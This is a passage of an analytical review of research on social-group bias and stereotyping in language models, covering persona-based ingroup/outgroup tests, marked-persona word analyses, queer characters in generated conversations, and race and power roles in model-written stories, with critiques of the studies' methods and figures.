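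Topic therefore isn't the whole explanation, and it is distinct from self-promotion. A shoe shop's website and a customer's complaint are both about shoes, but the shop writes "We are proud of our quality" and the customer writes "They are falling apart after a week". Controlling for topic doesn't remove this difference, even though neither sentence is about an outgroup.

A sentence can also be negative in tone without being hostile. Liu and colleagues gave one of their labelling programs "They are hesitant and lost" as an example of a negative sentence, but it could just as easily express sympathy as contempt. Prama and colleagues found "victim" and "vulnerable" among the words that made "they" sentences less happy. In the stereotype content model, people feel pity towards some outgroups and disgust towards others, and a program that counts unhappy words will treat the two alike. Pity can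 still be a form of othering, but most readers won't take "outgroup hostility" to include it.

The names of the two measures come from social identity theory, where they describe people who want their own group to do better than the other. The title of Savcisens's commentary goes further, saying that models act as if they belong to a group. But a model's "we" doesn't refer to a fixed group. The Bristol boys knew which group was theirs and gave up money to keep it ahead, while the models only continued sentences in roughly the tone that people use on the web.

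The test also lacks a neutral comparison. Both of Hu and colleagues' measures compare "we" with "they", so neither can show which of the two is unusual. A third opening, such as "The neighbours are", would help to separate favouritism from hostility, which Brewer found need not go together. If 22 per cent of those sentences were negative, the same share as for "they", the gap would come from unusually positive sentences about "us". If only 12 per cent were negative, it would come from unusually negative sentences about "them".

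## Tests in which a model speaks as a member of a group

When a language model continues the words "We are", the prompt doesn't specify which group "we" refers to. Researchers can specify the group by giving the model a persona, such as a Republican or a person with impaired vision. They can then check whether the model's answers become hostile toward other groups and whether they resemble what real members of the group say.

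### Personas and opposing values

Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, tested GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in six languages. The models rated their agreement with individualist statements, such as that one should live independently of others, and collectivist ones. They rated them from 1 to 9, first without a persona and then with one. The persona was someone who attached "extremely more importance" to individualism in English, French and German, and to collectivism in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

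The researchers called the rise in agreement with the persona's own values ingroup bias, and the fall in agreement with the opposite values outgroup bias. In English, the persona raised GPT-3.5's agreement with individualism from 7.00 to 8.49 and lowered its agreement with collectivism from 7.37 to 3.41. Across the six languages, outgroup bias averaged 3.96 points and ingroup bias 1.15, an outgroup-to-ingroup ratio of 3.45. The ratio was 5.18 for Gemini and 1.84 for Llama.

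These ratios are probably due in large part to the limits of the scale. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 already agreed with both sets of values, so in English its individualism score could rise by only 2 points, while its collectivism score could fall by 6.37. The first score rose by 75 per cent of the maximum possible, and the second fell by 62 per cent. Across all six languages, the same calculation gives averages of 71 per cent for ingroup bias and 61 per cent for outgroup bias, so the threefold difference disappears.

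Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, applied the same idea to American politics, mainly with GPT-4o. The model rated six Republican and six Democratic statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), 100 times each. The Republican persona read "You are a Republican", followed by a sentence about wanting fewer government services. The Democratic one wanted more. For either persona:

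ingroup bias = agreement with own side's statements with the persona − agreement without it

outgroup bias = agreement with other side's statements with the persona − agreement without it

| | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican persona | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democratic persona | −2.54 | 2.84 |

The Republican persona produced an ingroup bias of 2.43 and an outgroup bias of −2.97, which are fairly close in size. The Democratic persona's figures were 0.41 and about −1, but GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with Democratic statements that its score for them could rise by only 0.57. As shares of the largest possible change, the two biases are nearly equal for each persona, at 54 and 55 per cent for the Republican and 72 and 69 per cent for the Democrat.

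The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. *I Am Not Them* also includes a political test of GPT-3.5, in which the Republican persona raised agreement with conservative statements by 1.71 points and lowered agreement with liberal ones by 1.79. In both papers, outgroup bias looks much larger than ingroup bias when the model already agrees with the persona's own values, because that agreement then has little room to rise. (Confusingly, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2026) later published the political study under the title *I Am Not Them* as well.)

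Neither paper shows a model becoming hostile toward people. One of the Republican statements is that mothers may have careers but should be homemakers first, and a Democrat can reject it without thinking less of Republicans. The personas also specified which values the models should prefer. When Dong and colleagues removed the word "individualism" or "collectivism" from the cultural personas and kept only the description, GPT-3.5's average outgroup bias fell from 3.96 to 2.52.

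*Persona Setting Pitfall* proposes using personas to correct a model's existing bias. Without a persona, GPT-4o favoured Democratic statements by 3.96 points. With a Republican persona, it favoured Republican statements by 1.44 points, a smaller bias in the opposite direction. An instruction not to discriminate on political grounds reduced the original bias only to 3.00 points.

A repeat of the test used hostile statements about each sex, such as "Women are too easily offended". GPT-4o rejected those about women more firmly (−2.58) than those about men (−1.06). When it was told to suppose that it was a man, the scores became −2.08 and −1.80, and the gap fell from 1.52 to 0.28. But 40 per cent of that narrowing came from objecting less to hostile statements about women. Telling it not to discriminate by gender narrowed the gap almost as much, to 0.43. With the woman persona, GPT-4o objected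 slightly less to hostility towards women, its supposed ingroup, which doesn't fit the theory either.

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) describes a test in which a model with a persona read a short account of someone's experience and predicted how strongly that person had felt an emotion. The researchers gave both the persona and the person in the account a race, nationality or religion. Llama-3.1-8B predicted stronger emotions when the two belonged to the same group. The prompt did not ask the persona to prefer anybody, so this result is better evidence of a difference between "us" and "them" than a persona's agreement with a party's values. A low prediction isn't a lack of sympathy, but it could lead to text that understates what outsiders feel.

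### Groups with no history

A model can't have learned from its training text what one newly invented team, such as Blue, thinks of another, such as Gold, though it may have learned what Republicans tend to say about Democrats. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) used invented teams to test fifteen OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. Each model decided how to divide ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other.

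In one version, the model could keep no points for itself, as in the Bristol experiments. In that version, twelve of the OpenAI models favoured their own team by more than 3 points because of the label alone, typically by about 6. When they could keep some of the points, the effect fell to about 2 points. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 9.57 to 2.25. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly in both versions.

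Points are worth nothing to a model, so only the prompt's description of the choice changed. Chen suggests that a free choice between two teams invites the model to play the role of a team member. This resembles the old objection that Tajfel's participants were doing what they thought he wanted. The objection seems more persuasive here, because deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" halved the share of all-or-nothing splits in one test.

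The choices the models saw other players make affected them more than the group label did. Favouritism rose by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models after ten rounds in which they could see one another's choices. Chen then replaced the real record of choices with invented ones. Favouritism almost vanished when the record showed everyone dividing the points evenly. When it showed the model's own team favouring the other team, all 15 OpenAI models did the same.

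GPT-6 Astra was even-handed in live games, but it favoured its own team by 5.6 points after reading a record in which both teams favoured their own. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own team by only 0.8 points after reading such a record, although it readily copied generosity towards outsiders. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they observe and don't acquire an identity. The results for smaller models depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Still, Chen's explanation fits the results from the invented records better than social identity theory does, because that theory doesn't explain why people would favour the other team just because their teammates do.

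### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

A persona can sound unlike the people it is supposed to represent even when it expresses no hostility. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) examined this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of a group member, such as a woman living in America.

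The researchers asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, what the person thinks about political issues such as immigration, and how they judge certain pieces of text. They collected 100 answers from each source for each identity and question. They then removed words that named the group and checked whether the model's answers were closer to the members' or to the imitators'.

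One of their methods turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as an embedding does for a word. For each model answer, it finds the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an imitator, then compares the average distance to members with the average distance to imitators. The researchers used six measures because different ways of comparing free text can give different results. With four models, they had 24 comparisons for each identity and question.

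On the question about life in America, the answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The tasks about judging text showed no such effect, partly because people's identities made little difference to their answers.

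In one such imitation, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border or the faces of people seeking entry. A person with impaired vision has no particular reason to mention their eyesight when asked about immigration. The answer is not hostile, but it treats the person as a special case even on a subject that has nothing to do with the disability.

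Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely identifies its author's group. A blind woman writing about immigration usually doesn't mention that she is blind, so little in the text links her opinions to the words "blind person". Those words appear more often in text about blind people, much of it written by people who can see. This is the reporting bias described earlier, and it can also affect unmarked groups. White Americans seldom describe themselves as White, which would explain why the model's account of being White sounded like accounts by people who aren't White.

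If this explanation is right, a name should work better than a label, because people's names often appear beside what they wrote. The researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members, though they still differed. Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for White men and women.

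### Answers that are too alike

In the same experiment, models gave less varied answers than people for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three. Asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant wrote about using both "he" and "they".

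Wang and colleagues call this flattening. It also happened to men, White people and people without disabilities, so it isn't othering by itself. It does more harm to groups that writers already portray as all alike, but a separate comparison is needed to show that models flatten some groups more than others.

Raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, from 1 to 1.4 didn't solve the problem. Its vocabulary became as varied as people's only at 1.4, when its sentences no longer made sense. Even then, its answers varied less in meaning than people's.

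One possible cause is that the most common answer is the safest guess. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, work this out for a model that is rewarded whenever its answer matches the opinion of a randomly chosen member of a group. If a share p of the group holds one of two opinions, and the model gives that opinion with probability q, then:

chance of a match = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

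If 60 per cent of the group holds the opinion, a model that gives each opinion as often as the group does will match a randomly chosen member 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the majority opinion will match 60 per cent of the time, so rewarding matches encourages a model to leave out the minority opinion.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the way models learn to predict text, but their argument doesn't easily apply to that stage. Training to predict the next word heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears, so the model does best by reproducing the 60–40 split. The reward for safe answers more likely comes from tuning. All four models in the experiment had been tuned in some way, so their answers can't show which stage caused the flattening.

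### Speaking as a member and predicting a group

Anyone who follows American news knows roughly what a Republican is supposed to think about immigration. To see how models respond when there is no such familiar answer, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) used 12 inkblots and abstract artworks in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In one task, 300 people named the objects, concepts and feeling that a picture brought to mind. In another, people predicted what members of two contrasting groups would name.

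GPT-4o mini and a Llama model did both tasks. For the first, the prompt gave them a bare persona, such as "You are a Republican". A program then tried to tell from each set of words which of the two groups it belonged to. It would be right half the time by guessing, so a higher score means that the groups' answers were easier to tell apart. These are the percentages it got right:

| | People, as themselves | People, predicting | GPT-4o mini, as a member | GPT-4o mini, predicting |
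|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans or Democrats | 49.3 | 65.0 | 50.5 | 90.4 |
| Men or women | 53.8 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 84.9 |
| City or country people | 50.8 | 74.9 | 55.6 | 95.4 |
| Morning or night people | 51.9 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Extroverts or introverts | 60.0 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 99.9 |

Real Republicans and Democrats interpreted the pictures in much the same way, and GPT-4o mini's interpretations were also similar whether it spoke as a Republican or a Democrat. People exaggerated the differences when predicting them, but GPT-4o mini's predictions depended almost entirely on the group. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination, because the predicted differences didn't match differences in what real members had said.

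The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The human predictions came from hundreds of people with different ideas about Republicans, while a single model answered the same prompt repeatedly. A consistent stereotype is easier to detect than many inconsistent ones. GPT-4o mini also sorted the answers, and it might recognise its own stereotypes. When Llama sorted them instead, the figure for politics fell to 83.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but it also fell for people, to 57.4 per cent.

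The prompt for the prediction task also included a false statement that research had found differences between the groups. This could have encouraged stereotypes, but the human participants were told the same thing and exaggerated less.

### What richer prompts change

A bare label such as "You are a Republican" seems to invite caricature from anyone, including an actor, because it gives no other information about the character. The imitators in Wang and colleagues' experiment also had only a label to work with. A label doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-4o mini hardly used it when asked about inkblots, which have no obvious connection with politics. Still, this risk is a good reason not to treat the response to one prompt as the model's settled view of a group.

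In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of prompt on five models. They identified a person by a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", a form-like description such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". They told the model to be this person, asked it to think of them, or presented the details as answers in an interview. The models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender.

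Names and interviews both reduced stereotyping. The researchers measured this partly by counting words that were unusually common for a group compared with White or male personas, a method from the earlier *Marked Personas* study. Typical words included "resilience" for Black women and "heritage" for Asian men. Google's Gemma-3 was prompted in English, but when it was told directly to be a Hispanic person, such as a Hispanic woman, 36.5 per cent of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none in the interview format.

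Fewer stereotypes don't necessarily mean a more accurate portrayal, because a model may not connect a name with a group. One model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues also compared the models' survey answers with those of real Americans. For the most accurate model, OLMo-2-7B, names were no better than labels, but when combined with an explicit description, the interview format reduced the average distance from people's answers from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers would have had a distance of 0.25. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random, mainly because it put nearly all its probability on one answer.

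Adding labels to a persona can make a model's answers less representative. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 personas built from sex, race, education and religion, in 395 combinations found in a 2020 American survey. When the personas left out religion, GPT-4's most likely answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose it, which about half of the survey's respondents also said. When the personas included religion, the most likely answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger, which fewer than a quarter of respondents had chosen. The model seems to have treated religion as almost determining a person's view on abortion, although real believers disagree with each other.

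A life story gives a model more detail about a person than a list of categories does. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had base models invent people by answering open interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The resulting stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, and the researchers used them as personas in surveys about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. The personas' answers matched those of real partisans up to 87 per cent more closely than answers from earlier kinds of persona did.

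In those surveys, real Democrats and Republicans rated their own party far above the other on traits such as morality and intelligence (d above 2), so a persona that was fair to both parties would have been a poor imitation. A model used to study what partisans think needs to reproduce their hostility accurately, even though that hostility would be out of place in a balanced article. Prama and colleagues found more outgroup hostility in text from conservative personas, but without a comparison with real conservatives, that hostility could be either accurate or exaggerated.

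Giving a model personal information about someone restores only some of the variety found in people's answers. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o mini what a participant had seen in three pictures and asked what that person would see in a fourth. Its answers varied more than with a bare persona, but were still more alike than people's. The test covered only answers the model gave as an individual, and these differed little between groups. The result is therefore evidence of sameness rather than stereotyping, although the paper's abstract treats it as evidence that stereotypes persist when a model has personal data. The test doesn't show whether such data would improve the model's predictions about groups.

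## Comparisons of how models portray different groups

Researchers who compare what a language model writes about different groups usually find differences in what it mentions rather than insults. For example, a model might write warmly about both a man and a Latina woman, but mention the man's jeans and the woman's vibrant heritage.

### Words that set a group apart

Much of this research builds on the method Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky used in *Marked Personas* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imagined people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, one for each combination of five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White) and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). For each group, they collected 15 answers to each of six versions of the prompt, which gave 90 descriptions per group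 from each model and 2,700 in total.

The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in descriptions of a marked group. They treated White people and men as unmarked, because earlier studies had found that English web text takes them as the default. For each word, they calculated a z-score:

z = (log odds of the word for the marked group − log odds for the unmarked group) ÷ standard error

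Before calculating the odds, they added the word's count in the rest of the collection to both sides, so that a rare word couldn't score highly by luck. Suppose "resilience" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about Black women, 5 times in 10,000 words about White people and 20 times in 40,000 words about everyone else. Adding the last figures to the other two gives 50 and 25 uses in 50,000 words:

difference in log odds = ln(50 ÷ 49,950) − ln(25 ÷ 49,975) = 0.69

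standard error = √(1/50 + 1/25) = 0.245

z = 0.69 ÷ 0.245 = 2.8

A word counted as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96, so "resilience" qualifies. If "accordion" appeared three times for Black women, never for White people and twice elsewhere, its score would be only 1.1. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass the test against both White personas and personas of men. A few words may still pass by chance when researchers test a whole vocabulary, but two other ways of finding distinctive words gave similar lists.

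The words for White personas mostly described hair, eyes and skin, such as "blonde", "blue" and "pale". The words for men included "beard", "jeans" and "sports". The words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", those for Middle Eastern women "hijab" and "modest", and those for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The words "culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished the descriptions of several groups from those of White people. The descriptions of nonbinary people repeatedly used "gender", "identity" and "norms".

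Short stories followed the same pattern. Apart from explicit labels, the only distinctive words in stories about unmarked groups were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and stories about women of colour were more likely to mention dreams and hard work.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions with ones written by people. In an earlier study, Black and White Americans had described themselves, then described themselves again as if they were a member of the other race. Cheng and colleagues counted how many words in each description came from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. The models used more of these words than people did, but only neutral or pleasant-sounding ones such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy", "violent" or "criminal".

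Oddly, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. One began by describing a White man as "generally tall and athletic". Cheng and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust fixed lists and instead identify distinctive words from the text itself. That seems right, but their claim that models stereotype more than people do relies on the same lists, so this result weakens that claim too. Their comparison between groups is more reliable because it doesn't use the lists.

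### How praise can set people apart

None of the main distinctive words was negative. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average tone of the descriptions was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. It isn't obvious why anyone should object to text this positive.

Some compliments imply hardship, since people can only be resilient if they have something to withstand. The models used "resilient" and "resilience" mainly for Black women and other women of colour, which makes hardship seem part of who these women are. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "strong Black woman" with psychological distress and poorer health. That research is about women who live with the expectation to be strong, so it doesn't show that reading a chatbot's description has the same effect.

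Praise can also suggest that a person is an exception in their group. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Readers usually assume that writers mention things for a reason, so if only women are called independent, a reader may conclude that independence is unusual in a woman. Cheng and colleagues suspect these words came from attempts to counter stereotypes, which would mean the attempts partly backfired.

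People can also speak kindly of a group they exclude. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people described children with Down syndrome as friendly and affectionate but hesitated to have them in ordinary classrooms. This is close to pity in the stereotype content model, in which people see a group as warm but not competent.

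Tuning may make a model's descriptions of every group more positive without changing how the groups compare. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups, including gay men, bisexual people and nonbinary people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings than people did but ranked the groups in a similar order. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not follow this pattern. In longer texts, the models' descriptions of bisexual and nonbinary people focused on hardship.

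*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models imitated the dialect, their text contained stereotypes about Black Americans' upbringing but was more positive than text by people. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how models portray disability, uses the term "positive idealization" for portraying a group only through flattering traits, which ignores differences between individuals.

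Developers may have missed stereotypes that sound positive because they were looking for abuse. In a guide that OpenAI published for people who rate its models' answers, the item closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "Denigrates a protected class". Describing a Black woman as resilient would not count as denigrating. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had used this guide for the models they tested, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

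A word that is distinctive of a model's portrayals of a group is better evidence of othering if members of the group seldom use it about themselves. "Strong" may therefore be weaker evidence in portrayals of Black women, since a Black woman might call herself strong.

### Personas and the people they stand for

In *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), 126 Americans answered six questions about themselves, including what their average day was like and what they were good at. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as imagined people who matched the participants. Some prompts gave only a race, others added age and gender, and the fullest also gave an occupation, nationality and relationship status. The models produced 1,512 personas in total.

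The researchers used the same kind of z-score to find distinctive words, with White people as the reference group. These are some of them:

| Group | Models' personas | People's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | community, resilience, jazz, uplift | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
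| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, design |
| White | hiking, town, kids, husband | husband, home, southern, children |

The models' texts mentioned race even when the prompt supplied a job and a relationship to write about. They were also more cheerful in tone than the participants' own texts. For Hispanic people, the average tone was 0.81 in the models' texts and 0.48 in the participants' own. The models' texts about minority groups also resembled one another more than their texts about White people did.

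Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this algorithmic othering, in which a minority identity becomes very visible but less authentic. But part of the gap between models and people may come from the prompts. The prompt "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" draws attention to race, while the participants knew only that the study was about how people describe themselves. Comparing the models' personas with each other avoids this problem, because the prompts also specified when a persona was White, and the models wrote about hiking and husbands for those personas.

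The participants' lists also contain familiar associations, such as "math" and "anime" on the Asian list. Only 26 participants were Asian, so a few people with the same interest could have put a word on that list.

*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) applied the method to a more practical task, feedback on students' writing. The essays stayed the same and only the description of the student changed, for example by race, gender or learning needs. The language of the feedback shifted systematically with the description. This is harder to excuse than a stereotyped self-portrait, because the model had an essay to respond to and not just a description of a person.

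### Queer characters in everyday settings

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) examines conversations in which a person's sexuality or gender identity should hardly matter. The October 2026 revision covers four models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), Llama 3.3 70B (Meta), Gemma 3 27B (Google) and Qwen3.5-35B (Alibaba), in five settings: housing, medical appointments, work, letters of recommendation and everyday talk between friends.

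The prompts used three sets of labels: queer labels such as "gay man" and "trans woman", unmarked labels ("man", "woman" and "person"), and labels that named people as not queer, such as "straight man" or "cis woman" ("cis" means not transgender). Without the third set, a difference between "gay man" and "man" might only show that any extra label changes what a model writes.

When a friend asked about the holidays, Gemma's cis man planned a small gathering with his ageing parents. Its gay man complained that his family didn't understand him, and that an aunt had asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Either reply would be fine on its own, so the researchers compared the topics of thousands of replies. For a setting c and two groups g₁ and g₂, they defined topic divergence as:

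δ(c, g₁, g₂) = JSD[P(topic | c, g₁) ‖ P(topic | c, g₂)]

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of proportions are from their average. If M is the average of P and Q, then:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ × Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's conversations about a male tenant are about discrimination and 90 per cent are about the rent, while the split for a gay tenant is 50–50. The average of the two splits is 30 per cent discrimination and 70 per cent rent. The sums for the two tenants are about 0.17 and 0.13, and the divergence is their average, 0.15. Identical splits would score 0, and conversations with no topics in common would score 1.

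For all four models and all five settings, the topics for queer people differed from those for both other groups by a statistically significant amount. Some of these differences may be small, because with thousands of texts even a small difference is significant. The score is the same whichever group is compared with the other, so it doesn't measure which group has the narrower range of topics. The researchers also warn against comparing scores between settings or models.

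Conversations with queer people more often turned to pronouns, misgendering and discrimination. Medical conversations with them were disproportionately about sexual health or transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. Real transgender patients report a similar problem, called "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask about their gender during visits for something else.

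Ghosal and colleagues also removed all the identity terms from the texts and had a simple program guess whether each one had been labelled queer, labelled not queer or left unmarked. It recognised the queer texts more often than either of the other kinds in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. In gpt-oss's workplace conversations, for example, it correctly identified 86 per cent of the queer texts, 46 per cent of those labelled not queer and 42 per cent of the unmarked ones.

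The two exceptions were Llama's medical conversations, where the program recognised 92 per cent of patients labelled straight or cis and 91 per cent of queer patients, and Qwen's recommendation letters, where it recognised 84 per cent of unmarked people and 73 per cent of queer people. The other gaps may be somewhat inflated, because 20 of the 32 labels were queer and a program of this kind can favour its largest category.

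People could often tell which speakers were queer as well. LGBTQ+ raters read 204 of the everyday conversations from Gemma and 204 from Llama, again without identity terms, and judged whether each speaker was queer, with three raters per text. The researchers assumed that some texts gave a clear signal and that raters guessed at random on the rest, and estimated that 38 per cent of Gemma's queer texts and 74 per cent of Llama's were still recognisable.

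These figures count "undecided" as a guess of "queer". Counting it the other way changes them only to 37 and 70 per cent, but the estimates for the other texts are much less stable. The study therefore shows that queer identity often remains visible after the labels are removed, but not how much more visible it is than other identities.

The researchers report that the three groups were more alike in recommendation letters, which shared many topics. They take this as a sign that models can avoid this kind of othering. This is plausible, since a letter about a student's work has little reason to mention family quarrels. But the evidence is less clear than they suggest. Queer letters were about equally far from both other groups' letters, which doesn't mean that they were close to either. The program also recognised 92 per cent of Gemma's queer letters, and "resilience" was one of the words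 that identified them.

### Stories that name no group

Most people who ask a chatbot for a story don't specify anybody's race. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, using prompts that mentioned no race, gender or sexuality. Half of the prompts involved no difference in power, such as a request for a story about an American student who excels in science. The other half gave one character more power than another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The stories were about classrooms, workplaces and personal relationships.

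The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. For each name, they used the records of 27 million Florida voters, supplemented with data from Wikipedia, to estimate how likely a person with that name was to belong to each race. They counted a name that was 75 per cent White as three-quarters of a White character. They then calculated two ratios:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the population

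subordination ratio = group's share of weaker roles ÷ group's share of stronger roles

In the stories without a power difference, 71 to 84 per cent of characters were White, depending on the model and setting. The typical representation ratio was 1.25 to 1.34 for White people and 0.22 to 0.66 for other races. Nonbinary characters appeared at about a tenth of the rate expected from population figures.

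Other groups became more visible once the story needed somebody to help. These are the numbers of classroom stories in which some of the names appeared:

| Name | Excelling student, no power difference | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
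| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times, a subordination ratio of 37. Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times, a ratio of 0.54. Maria was the struggling student in about 18 per cent of the 75,000 stories that had both roles. In a 2025 summary of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that Juan appeared in Claude's stories as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once.

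In one of Claude's stories, John is the best student in his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico. Spanish is her native language, but she has trouble reading and writing it. The story is friendly throughout and ends with Maria excelling.

The design of the prompts probably accounts for some of this. In the examples that Shieh and colleagues give, the word "American" describes the star student, the mentor or the doctor, but not the person they help. This could easily lead a model to make the other character foreign. That would help to explain Maria from Mexico and Ahmed from Cairo, but not why the models chose Spanish or Arabic names rather than French ones. It explains Jamal less well, because the name is common among Black Americans.

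Names are also only a rough guide to race. The name Sarah doesn't establish that a character is White, and some readers may imagine her as Black. The largest ratios come from names that rarely appear in the stronger role, so a few more stories could change those ratios substantially. None of this explains the difference between Maria and Sarah, since both names appear thousands of times.

A prompt can also describe a character without mentioning any group. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (*The Personality Trap*, 2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to fit each set, including the person's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. All the people Llama 3.2 3B invented were White, male and heterosexual, and 99 per cent of those GPT-4o invented were White.

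The researchers then changed the answers to give every person the highest possible score for psychoticism. In this questionnaire, the word refers to a personality trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and sometimes with creativity. The percentage of LGBTQ+ people changed as follows:

| Model | Original answers | Maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 94.1 |
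| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism with being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as disorders. But at maximum psychoticism, the people GPT-4o created were also almost all politically progressive and more often had creative jobs, which suggests a milder stereotype, perhaps of an unconventional artist rather than a dangerous person. The test shows that GPT-4o and Claude made antisocial people queer, but it didn't check whether the reverse is also true.

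The models that changed least were hardly fairer. They wrote almost no LGBTQ+ people under any condition, so they had no stereotype to show.

### What a good portrayal would be

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that it is often a mistake to treat a difference between groups as a sign that something is wrong, as most of these studies do. They found that a model could do perfectly well on 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models by ignoring group differences. But American law lets a synagogue restrict its search for a director to Jews, and the US military draft has applied only to men, so a model that denies these differences is wrong about the facts. The researchers see the same kind of failure in the images of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced in 2024.

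They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. Each question offers either group or "no difference" as an answer. They scored models in two ways:

difference awareness = correct group chosen ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct group chosen ÷ (correct group chosen + times a group was chosen when there was no difference)

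A model that always answers "no difference" gets 0 for difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a difference, gets a perfect 1. But it also picks a group in the 8,000 cases where it shouldn't, so its contextual awareness is 8,000 ÷ 16,000 = 0.5. A good model needs high scores on both. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that existing ways of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising real differences.

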